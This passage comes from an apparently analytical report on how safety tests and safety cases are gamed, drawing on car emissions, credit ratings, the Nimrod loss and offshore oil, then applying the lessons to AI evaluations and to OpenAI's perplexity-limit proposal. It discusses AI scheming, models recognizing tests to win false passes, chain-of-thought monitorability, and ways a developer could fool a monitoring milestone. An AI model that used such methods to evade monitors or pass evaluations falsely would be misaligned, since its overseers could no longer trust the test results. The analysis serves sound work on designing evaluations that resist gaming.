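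The evidence from cars partly supports Barr, because their laboratory test was entirely public and the gap grew for as long as the test stayed the same. The Fed can update its models, but Barr argues that yearly rounds of comment will slow the updates, and he saw the frozen capital requirements as an early example. It is too early to know who is right. If Barr is, banks' holdings should grow fastest in assets for which the Fed's model predicts smaller losses than the banks' own models do.

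Barr points out that the Fed cannot "un-disclose" its models. A bank that has learned the Fed's equations can use them until the Fed changes its whole approach. This concern applies less to AI tests, because a regulator can replace the tasks in them.

### How each distortion came to light

| Distortion | What exposed it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen's software | Outside researchers measured emissions in use | About five years after the first affected cars |
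| Tuning for the fuel test | Drivers' fuel use, compared with official figures | While the gap was still growing |
| German banks' risk estimates | Defaults, compared with loans under fixed rules | After borrowers had defaulted |
| CDO ratings | The agency's own model and later downgrades | After investors had bought the debt |

Measuring under different conditions was faster than waiting for losses, and it did not require the manufacturer's cooperation. Outsiders can do the same with an AI model that is on sale by giving it realistic work that doesn't resemble the release test, but they can't do this with an agent that a company uses only internally.

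Exposing the gaming was also not enough to stop it. Regulators could act against Volkswagen within about a year of the first measurements because it had broken the law. The carmakers that tuned their cars for the test had mostly stayed within the law, and the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption kept growing for years after the ICCT began to publish it.

The inflated credit ratings could have been exposed much sooner. When the agency rated a CDO, it already had both its model's result and its own more generous one. If it had published both, investors could have asked about the difference before they bought.

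## Safety cases in aviation and offshore oil: when the document replaces the safety

The author of a safety case chooses the whole argument, and so has even more room to reach the answer the customer wants than a credit analyst who can adjust a rating. British inquiries into accidents in industries that have long used safety cases found that companies often wrote the cases to satisfy a requirement and learned little from them.

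### From rules to arguments after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 of the 226 men on board. The inspection company TÜV Rheinland (2018) lists what went wrong. The permit system, meant to tell each shift what equipment was out of service, was inadequate or bypassed, and nobody reviewed it at shift changes. The firefighting water system was not working, the crew had too little evacuation training, and managers were slow to make decisions.

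Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations. As a result, enforcement moved from the Department of Energy to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, and regulations in 1992 required safety cases offshore.

Until 1974, British safety law consisted mostly of mandatory solutions for particular industries, which regulators added after accidents. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, regulators could not realistically keep these rules up to date with technology. An operator could therefore follow every rule even if none covered the plant's main danger. A new law in 1974 set goals instead of solutions, and Cullen applied the same idea offshore. He described a safety case as the means by which an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities", and wanted it to be part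 of a continuing dialogue with the regulator.

Rule-following explains only part of the Piper Alpha disaster, since workers who bypass a permit system are ignoring a rule. But an operator writing an honest safety case would have to consider what happens if a permit goes missing while the water pumps are off, which separate rules about permits and pumps don't require.

Cullen later investigated a fatal train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarizes the evidence he heard about how railway companies used their safety cases. Companies relied on outside consultants and wrote their safety cases mainly to comply with the regulations. A former railway inspector testified that auditors followed paper trails when they should have checked the work on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety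 case itself was adequate. The railways had developed a compliance culture, in which people treated a completed requirement as proof of safety. Cullen had recommended safety cases for the offshore industry partly to prevent this.

### How the Nimrod safety case went wrong

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's investigation of the causes, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and run back along the aircraft into a compartment containing a very hot air duct. The flaws that made this possible dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, long before anyone wrote a safety case for the Nimrod.

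Regulations introduced in 2002 required a safety case for military aircraft. The Nimrod's took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Nimrod Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, acted as independent adviser.

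Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the Review's summary of the work on the aircraft's safety case. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the hot duct, numbered H73, was both open and unclassified. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The ministry's team had left a relatively junior person to manage the project, and it signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. It then had to classify the remaining hazards itself, and marked H73 "Tolerable".

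The Military Aviation Authority, which now regulates British military flying, lists some of the errors in the finished document.

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| Crews used the duct only to start the engines | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the duct had none |
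| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

If the one-in-a-million figure covered all the couplings on an aircraft, it would have taken about 3,000 Nimrods flying day and night to produce a leak every fortnight. A mechanic could have corrected the figure, and any pilot could have corrected the claim about the duct. But the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base were not involved in preparing the safety case, and very few of them even knew it existed. The full version was available on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

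### Why nobody looked harder

The people working on the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, because an aircraft type that has a fatal fire once every 30 years on average still has a 37% chance of going 30 years without one.

The Nimrod's record was also less relevant than it looked. The RAF made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature only in about 1989 and began using the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. At least three Nimrods had already crashed or ditched for other reasons, one after a fire the crew could not put out. In November 2004, while the safety case was still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. The Review says this should have been a "wake up call".

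A tidy diagram can hide similar reasoning. In 2008, Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York whose warnings Haddon-Cave endorsed, described a common example. The safety case's author claims that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and cites as evidence the hazard log, where a team tracks each danger. But the log may contain much weaker arguments than the claim suggests, and it can't show whether the team identified all the hazards. Anyone who opened the Nimrod's hazard log would have found much of the work unfinished.

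The safety researchers Andrew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for activity that produces confidence without information. QinetiQ's signature is an extreme example. Suppose 10 of every 100 safety cases miss a fatal hazard. A careful reviewer who catches eight of those 10 and approves the 90 sound ones leaves two flawed cases among the 92 approved, or about 2%. If a reviewer approves all 100 unread, 10% of the approved cases are flawed. A customer who mistakes the second reviewer for the first will believe the review has cut the risk by nearly four-fifths, although it has not changed the risk.

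The Nimrod safety case was therefore a false pass, and it involved more than one kind of gaming. BAE Systems selected what to disclose, while the ministry's team relabelled an open hazard as acceptable. The Review describes BAE's selective disclosure as deliberate but attributes much of the rest to complacency. The false claim about fire suppression may itself have done harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to investigate the fire risk.

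### Haddon-Cave's remedies

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but change how they were written. He wanted to rename them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risks and stop assuming the aircraft was safe. The regulator and the armed forces would write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one short document, backed by a single register of risks. The document would have to give "reasonable confirmation" that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

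The ministry adopted these ideas only in part. The Military Aviation Authority's manual reproduces his criticisms at length and requires the people accountable for the risk to use a safety case to show how they manage it. But it keeps the old name and still defines the document as a compelling case that a system is safe. The authority also acknowledges that safety cases too often collect evidence without clearly linking it to the claim of safety. A fatal accident and a scathing public report did not reliably fix the problem, even in the organization with the most reason to learn from them.

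His proposal to write safety cases in-house also means something different for an AI company. In the air force, it involves people who will be on the aircraft if the argument is wrong. An AI developer already writes its own safety cases, and its staff know the model well, but they also want to release it, and they bear only a small part of the risk.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks the safety case format itself is at fault. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) gives the best-known version of the argument, which is that people asked to argue for safety will look for evidence of safety, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Suppose two engineers receive the same records of fuel leaks. One must show that the leaks are under control, so she looks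 for inspections and repairs. The other must find a way for leaking fuel to start a fire, so he looks for hot surfaces. Even if both are honest and competent, only the second is likely to find the duct that is hot enough to ignite the fuel.

Leveson extended the argument in *NYTimes*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers. She wrote that reviewers have the same bias as authors, and that regulators would need an impractical level of expertise to judge each argument individually. She preferred prescriptive rules based on past experience, arguing that engineers who have to follow a set process don't choose what to tell the regulator and so can't ignore the negative evidence.

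Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in the same discussion by asking why assessors in civil aviation did not suffer badly from confirmation bias. Another engineer, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, wrote that good assessors work in the same way under both systems, and that some companies submit the same arguments for the same equipment to both. He had seen no systematic bias. These are experienced people's impressions, and reviewers would probably not notice a bias they shared with authors. The second engineer did find bias in a prescriptive standard, however. It lets companies reuse old software as "proven in use", and he considered its requirements weak. The Nimrod safety case rested on much the same assumption about the aircraft.

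Habli, Hawkins and Alexander (2021), in *Safety Cases*, defend the method more cautiously. They reject some criticisms as resting on false premises, such as the idea that companies only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research that found it extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of the bias.

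Leveson is probably right about the bias, and the fixed process she prefers limits what a company can leave out of its report, but the company can still prepare for that process. European carmakers, for example, followed a fixed laboratory procedure and still chose the lightest version of each car to test. Prescriptive rules also need a history of accidents, and frontier AI has very little. Her point about expertise is harder to answer for AI, because many of the people best able to judge an argument about a new model work for the company that built it.

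### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that safety cases work. Sujan and colleagues (2016), who reviewed safety cases in several industries, cite studies that found a lack of evidence that they are effective as a tool of regulatory oversight. Habli and colleagues point out that one could ask whether any safety activity works, and that for most there is no good answer either. This is a fair reason not to single out safety cases, but it does not show that they work.

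Accident counts alone could hardly show whether safety cases work. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of disasters, from one every 20 years to one every 40. The chance of 20 years without a disaster rises from 37% to 61%, so such a period would be only weak evidence that safety cases helped. Cullen's inquiry also led to changes in training, equipment and enforcement at about the same time. A better study would count smaller events, such as gas leaks, and compare similar operators who adopted safety cases in different years. It would also have to check that operators had not simply begun to report fewer leaks.

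Accident reports offer more detail, but it is easy to read too much into them. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees spend their time writing arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. It gives the Nimrod as its example and says the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor. But that report, the Nimrod Review, also concluded that a competent safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss, and Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases "invaluable". The accident shows how badly a safety case can fail, but not how many accidents better ones have prevented, because flights that land safely don't lead to inquiries.

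How well safety cases work probably depends heavily on the quality of the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on regulatory culture among the standing criticisms of the method. If that criticism is correct, good results in nuclear power would not necessarily carry over to an industry where companies mostly approve their own safety cases.

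### Would older practice help frontier AI?

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. Several influential papers justify safety cases for AI by pointing out that other dangerous industries use them. According to Feakins and colleagues, this justification fails if AI developers leave out the techniques those industries rely on.

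Their main complaint is that much of the AI literature starts from a finished model and relies mainly on tests to judge whether it is safe to deploy. An aircraft, they write, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one part of the argument. They want AI developers to start with a list of hazards, eliminate or reduce each one during development, and keep updating the safety case until they retire the system. They also object to separate safety cases for each stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect risks at another. This objection would apply to OpenAI's 2026 guidelines, which cover only reinforcement learning.

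Some of their complaints apply directly to pass conditions. They criticize a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its context. They also cite a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. A developer could improve the test results in such a case without anyone having to explain why they matter.

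Starting the safety case early would make some kinds of gaming harder. Kelly warned of the "apologetic safety case", which a team assembles after finishing the design, when a redesign would cost too much. A developer with a finished model and a launch date is in that position. If it had kept a record of every hazard, test and submitted checkpoint since before training, a reviewer could see how many attempts came before a pass and whether the training data contained near-copies of the test. This works only if the developer can't edit the record afterwards and the reviewer reads it.

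A hazard log would not be enough by itself. The Nimrod team had one, and it included H73. If the ministry had also banned flights while any catastrophic hazard remained open, the aircraft would have been grounded only until the project team marked H73 "Tolerable", which the team did even without such a rule. An AI developer could close a hazard in the same way. In one example, Feakins and colleagues describe a training method that, according to OpenAI and Apollo Research, can reduce scheming, the hidden pursuit of a model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the rest as residual risk. But a model that had become better at recognizing tests could produce the same figures, and the developer would then be accepting a much larger risk than the one in its log.

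Feakins and colleagues also recommend the ALARP principle, under which a developer must keep reducing a risk until the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Unlike a fixed limit, this gives the developer a reason to keep improving an agent that already passes. But ALARP depends on estimates that are easy to skew. Suppose a $50 million precaution might prevent a $100 billion disaster. If it lowers the chance of disaster by one in 1,000, it is worth $100 million and the developer must take it, but if it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it is worth $1 million and the developer can decline. Nobody can currently distinguish between those two probabilities for a rare AI disaster, so a developer could choose the convenient one in good faith.

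ALARP gives even less guidance for human extinction. Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction would appear to be infinite, and suggest that ALARP eases the problem. But no precaution is disproportionate to an infinite loss, so someone would first have to assign the loss a finite value.

They illustrate their approach with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to draw how evidence supports each claim in a safety case. They report that three-quarters of British military aircraft had safety cases in this notation by 2014, which is evidence that it is widely used but not that it makes aircraft safer. The top goal in their diagram is that the AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". Haddon-Cave warned that a team that starts such a diagram from the conclusion that a system is safe may make the logic fit. He had also seen diagrams that were yards long,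 and thought their complexity gave false comfort.

Their objection to risk cases is weaker still. An earlier AI paper suggested that reviewers read a risk case alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have rejected the method, which Haddon-Cave had designed as a replacement for safety cases. But the ministry's decision was about a name, and someone whose job is to argue that a model is dangerous would still counter the bias that Leveson describes.

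No experiment has yet compared AI safety cases written after training with those kept throughout it. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway criticize advocates of numerical confidence scores for offering an illustrative example where a controlled experiment or historical study is needed, and the same criticism applies here. A trial would be fairly cheap. Researchers could hide known faults in several small models, ask some teams to write a safety case after training and others to keep one throughout, and count the faults each group found and the hours it spent. If the second group produced longer documents but found no more faults, the older practice of keeping a safety case throughout would mostly be adding paperwork.

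## Writing criteria and handling evidence so that gaming is harder

A record of every hazard, test and checkpoint makes gaming harder only if the pass condition states in advance how the record affects the result. For example, if a company has tested twenty checkpoints, the one it submits should face a stricter test than if it were the only one tested. Simple arithmetic gives both how much stricter the test should be and how many runs are needed to show a low failure rate.

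### How many clean runs a limit needs

If an agent takes a harmful action in a fraction *p* of independent runs, the chance that *n* runs contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if *n* runs contain no harmful action, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n* (the "rule of three"). Showing that a rate is below 0.1% at that confidence takes about 3,000 runs with no harmful action.

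The invented company with the 0.1% limit allowed two harmful runs in 3,000. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.21%, so the agent could pass without good evidence that it met the limit. Allowing no harmful runs would fix this but would also fail most good agents. An agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would pass only 22% of the time, and its developer could reasonably argue for another try. A larger test better distinguishes an agent like this from one at the limit. If the company runs 30,000 tasks and allows 20 harmful runs, an agent at half the limit passes about 92% of the time and an agent at the limit about 4%.

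All this assumes independent runs. If the 3,000 tasks are a hundred variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the agent behaves the same way throughout a scenario, the company has in effect run 30 tests. A clean result then shows only that the rate is below about 10%. The method also doesn't work for the rarest harms, because showing that a rate is below one in a million would take three million clean runs. For such harms, a safety case has to rely on something else, such as containment.

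### Correcting for repeated attempts

In the retry calculation, twenty independent attempts raised an unsafe model's chance of passing from 5% to 64%. Keeping the overall chance at 5% requires an error rate of about 0.26% per attempt, found by solving (1 − *a*)²⁰ = 0.95 for the error rate *a*.

| Attempts | Error allowed in each attempt | Clean runs needed per attempt for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
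| 1 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 5 | 1.0% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 0.26% | 6,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 7,600 |

With twenty attempts, a test of *n* runs with no harmful actions supports an upper bound of only about 6/*n* on the rate of harmful actions. The required test length grows slowly with the number of attempts, but a longer test also fails more agents that are within the limit. If the limit is one harmful action per 1,000 runs, an agent at half that rate has only a 5% chance of getting through the required 6,000 runs without a harmful action. A company that wants a good chance of passing must therefore either pay for much larger tests or make fewer attempts.

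The correction accounts only for luck. It doesn't address flaws that no task can detect, and it doesn't help if the company makes twenty attempts and reports only one.

### Registering checkpoints and test runs

Correcting for multiple tests requires an honest count of attempts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) write in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that this is easy when the full set of tested hypotheses is known and does not depend on the held-out data. An advance register would supply that set. Before each run, the company would record which checkpoint it is testing, on which tasks and with what settings, whether the result will count toward the deployment decision, and its rule for throwing out broken runs. Afterwards it would add the result, good or bad.

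This makes it harder to game a condition through the choice of model or evidence, and it also restricts some changes of wording. The hypothetical team that threw out three of its five harmful runs could still have excluded the two with a broken file system, but only under a rule it had written beforehand and applied to the clean runs too.

Registration paperwork costs little compared with training, but it can discourage useful exploration. Engineers run hundreds of small tests to find out why a model misbehaves, and someone reading the register might think they were searching for a good score. The register should allow any number of exploratory runs, as long as none of them can later be used to decide whether the model passes.

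A developer can defeat a register of test runs by omitting some of them. Because it owns the computers, it can privately test fifty checkpoints on a close imitation of the release test and register only the best. A register is more reliable if someone else holds the tasks that decide release, because the developer then can't run them unrecorded. The developer can still use an imitation, which will be less useful only if those tasks differ substantially from the developer's own.

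### Separate measures and fresh tests

A developer needs some measures to guide training, and the simplest protection against gaming through training is to base the release decision on different measures. Kutasov and colleagues could tell narrow training from broader improvement only because they had audits that neither model had been trained on. But keeping the measures separate means the developer can't use transcripts of failures on the release test, which are the best material for fixing the model. One solution is to let the developer study the transcripts after a failure, then retire those tasks and use new ones for the next attempt.

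When evaluators rotate tests, the new tasks may be easier or harder than the old ones. The new ImageNet photographs, for example, were probably harder. Before replacing a test, evaluators should run several earlier models on both the old and new versions and adjust the pass mark. They should do this before seeing the new model's score, because adjusting the mark afterwards would mean changing the criterion once the result is known.

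New tasks also protect less than they seem to if they come from the same generator, as the parallel form did in the school study. Even tasks that nobody trains on become less reliable when a developer repeatedly checks results against them. Dwork and colleagues showed this with 10,000 records for training and 10,000 held out. Each record had 10,000 variables and a label that was pure chance, so no method could predict the labels correctly more than half the time. Their simulated analyst used the held-out data only to check each variable, kept those that seemed to predict the label in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest. Measured accuracy on the held-out data was over 63%, though the true figure was 50%.

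### Limiting what a test reveals

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, which answers questions about held-out data while revealing little of it. Suppose a company finds that its model refuses 92% of the dangerous requests in the company's practice set, and it submits this claim to an evaluator who has a secret set.

1. If the secret result is within about four points of 92%, the evaluator simply repeats 92%.
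2. If it is further away, say 81%, the evaluator reports that figure with a small random error and deducts one from a fixed budget.
3. When the budget runs out, the evaluator stops answering.

The evaluator also varies the four-point threshold slightly at random, so the company cannot trace small changes in the secret result. If the company's practice scores are accurate, it learns only that they are about right, but if it keeps overfitting, it uses up its budget. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the evaluator can answer grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, as long as the number of claims that fail the check grows more slowly than the square of that size. In their experiment, which used looser settings than the proof requires, the method removed the false 63%, and the analyst could still find a good predictor when they planted 20 slightly informative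 variables. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) regards the quadratic limit on failed claims as a weakness and proposes a version for a wider range of claims.

The reusable holdout works much better for measuring refusal rates than rare harms. Even without reuse, the standard bound behind this kind of guarantee requires about 1,200 tasks to measure a rate to within four percentage points, and over seven million to within 0.05 points. Methods designed for rare events need far fewer tasks but don't offer the same protection.

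For public rankings, Blum and Hardt (2015) suggest in *The Ladder* that a new score be released only when it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the participant sees the old score. Each new best raises the score to beat, so small differences due to luck soon stop producing feedback. On an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 20 submissions to 2,000 multiplies it by ten. Under the Ladder, the bound on the error rises by less than 50% for the same increase.

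Blum and Hardt tested this with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than chance, and combines them by majority vote. On an ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers, the combined guess appeared far better than chance but was worthless on other data. The Ladder showed only a small bias. It also had little effect on honest participants. When Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a real photo-rating competition, the rankings barely changed. Of the top ten entries, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from the winner after a correction for multiple comparisons, so choosing between close candidates by score was mostly luck.

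The simple form of the Ladder assumes one account per team. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An AI company could evade the limit without breaking any rule if its product teams submitted models separately, so the evaluator should count attempts by company.

A pass condition can reveal even less than the Ladder does if the evaluator answers only "pass" or "fail" and testing ends at the first pass. A company that reaches its twentieth attempt has then received nineteen fails, whatever the secret tasks were, so it cannot have tailored the twentieth model to those tasks. The correction for twenty attempts therefore holds even if the evaluator reuses the same tasks, although the limit per attempt is 0.25% instead of 0.26% because reused tasks make the errors dependent. This follows from a counting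 argument that Dwork and colleagues use, in which shorter answers leave fewer ways for later choices to depend on the data.

This protection also keeps the company from learning what went wrong, so it must reproduce the failure on its own tasks before it can repair the model. The protection works only if the company cannot read the test transcripts. The model would therefore have to run on computers that the company cannot inspect, which companies that guard their models closely will dislike.

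### Evidence whose errors differ

A condition can require several kinds of evidence, such as simulated tasks, an examination of the model's internals and a limited trial in real use. Suppose each of three tests wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models. If their errors are independent, only about one unsafe model in 8,000 passes all three. But if 4% of unsafe models recognize tests well enough to pass all three, the combined tests still pass about 4%, hardly better than one test alone. Additional evidence is most useful when it comes from a different situation, as on-road testing did for diesel cars.

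Requiring a model to pass every test makes it harder for a developer to select favorable evidence, and a narrow training fix is less likely to satisfy all the tests. However, more safe models will also fail. If each test passes 95% of safe models, three independent tests together pass 86%. A developer will then be tempted to average the results so that a good score on one test makes up for a bad score on another, which would remove most of the benefit. The condition should state beforehand what happens when test results conflict, such as limiting access until someone has explained the difference.

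Evaluators rarely know in advance how often two tests make the same errors. Jailbreak benchmarks gave similar results on ordinary models but diverged when agents optimized for one of them, so past agreement is a poor guide to shared errors. To find out, evaluators could plant known faults in small models and record which ones each test misses.

### Conditions on how a model is trained

Training narrowly for a test can produce results that look as good as those from honest training, so a condition may also restrict the training itself. It might forbid training on the decisive test or on material from the same generator. It might also forbid rewarding or penalizing the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because overseers read it to detect unsafe plans. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports on a position paper by researchers from several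 institutions, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The position paper recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability and develop ways to measure it, because there is no guarantee that models' reasoning will stay as easy to read as it is now.

Process conditions can expose gaming that no score would show. Reviewers need access to training data and reward functions to check these conditions, but companies treat both as trade secrets. The conditions may also rule out methods that would have made a model safer, and a list of forbidden methods will not cover those developed later. A developer could follow every item and treat that as proof of safety, as the railway companies did with their paperwork. Process conditions therefore work better alongside tests of the result than in place of them.

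### A limit based on perplexity

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay OpenAI published on November 22, 2026, shows how much these devices have to do. In it, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asks developers to agree on common limits on the power of their models, with perplexity as a main measure of that power. Developers would cross the first limit only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior.

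Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −log *p* over all tokens,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that number. Lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. OpenAI measures its base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet had further training, on a fixed snapshot of company code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

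| Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | About 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

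The middle column assumes natural logarithms and gives a geometric average.

After releasing its scores, OpenAI published a statement of principles. In it, the company calls perplexity, used alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for shared thresholds. It says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. It concedes that any such standard will require some judgment.

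Pachocki acknowledges four weaknesses in the measure:

- Developers use different test data and train on different mixtures of text, which makes their scores hard to compare.
- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chain-of-thought reasoning adds a great deal of capability without lowering perplexity.
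- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, small gains represent large advances.

The comparison problem may be worse than the essay suggests. If two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 80, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* found that differences in tokenization changed perplexity by up to 21.6% in a comparison of 19 models. On the logarithmic scale that is about 0.2, almost the whole gap between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76. Those were different models and a different text, so the error for frontier developers could be smaller. Measuring the loss per character would remove much of it. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026) adds that the score depends on the length of the input, so everyone would have to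 use the same settings.

Not knowing the floor also makes it hard to choose a limit. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if the floor is 0.60, but 60% if the floor is 0.66.

### Supporters and critics

OpenAI's Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing the company had published in some time, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Much of the praise from outside OpenAI was for the disclosure. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed it as great and rare transparency.

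thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, collects the reactions of several researchers. Ajeya Cotra of METR considers perplexity a natural measure to track and to set limits around. A colleague, speaking personally, was unsure that it was the right one but preferred it to a limit on computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computers. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. That is a serious problem for a limit meant to stop development before a dangerous ability appears, and the essay partly concedes it.

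thezvi supports publishing the scores but points out that they changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after the base model. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have missed most of it. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

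According to PYMNTS, Google DeepMind researchers said that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief said that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. The proposal also sets no first limit and no date. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

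Perplexity has several advantages as a criterion. Developers can measure it cheaply before they spend months turning a base model into a product. Evaluation awareness probably matters less than in a test of behavior, because the model only predicts a fixed text. Companies have also tried to lower perplexity for years without making it useless as a guide to progress. But a limit based on perplexity would give companies a reason to want high scores instead of low ones, and nobody knows whether the measure would remain useful under that pressure.

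### Meeting both halves without lowering risk

A developer could stay on the permitted side of a perplexity limit while its models became more dangerous. It could leave the base model unchanged and spend its money on reasoning, tools and groups of cooperating agents. If perplexity were measured only on code, it could train on less code and more biology. It could choose a tokenizer with longer tokens, which raises the loss per token. It could also report a checkpoint from before the final stage of pretraining and give that stage another name. A developer might make some of these choices for ordinary engineering reasons and still get a false pass.

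Companies could game the monitorability milestone mainly because its requirements are unsettled. Pachocki's example is developing a successor to today's monitors of written reasoning. A company could meet the literal wording by building a tool, whether or not it works. If the milestone required a detection rate, the company could test the monitor on obvious misbehavior, try many monitors and report the best, or use more reviewers in the test than it will have after release. It could also accept many false alarms to raise the rate. A monitor that flags 5% of a million daily tasks produces 50,000 alerts a day, and staff will stop reading them carefully.

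### A redrafted condition

The devices above suggest a longer condition. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The limit applies if a model reaches either of two marks. One is a loss per character, measured on secret text from several fields. The other is a score on capability tests that the finished model takes with its reasoning and tools.
2. Before training begins, the developer registers its planned checkpoints, tests and rules for excluding runs. An unexplained gap in the register counts as a failure.
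3. To go beyond the limit, the developer must show that its monitor catches all of 600 independent cases of planted unsafe behavior, with the staff and settings it will have in use. It may raise false alarms on no more than 0.1% of ordinary tasks.
4. The people who write those cases have not worked on the monitor. They report only a pass or a fail, and allow at most twenty attempts.
5. Reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen tasks from limited real use that the monitor did not flag, and find no serious unsafe action.
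6. The developer does not reward or penalize the reasoning that the monitor reads, and does not train on the decisive cases or anything from the same source.
7. A change to these terms applies only to models whose training has not begun, and the developer publishes later results under both versions.

The second mark in the first clause covers progress that perplexity misses. With up to twenty attempts allowed, 600 cases without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, by the 6/*n* rule. Finding no harm in the 3,000 unflagged tasks supports a rate below 0.1% for harm that the monitor overlooked, but only if the reviewers can recognize that harm and the review is done once. If the developer repeated the review until it came out clean, the 0.1% figure would need the same correction for repeated attempts.

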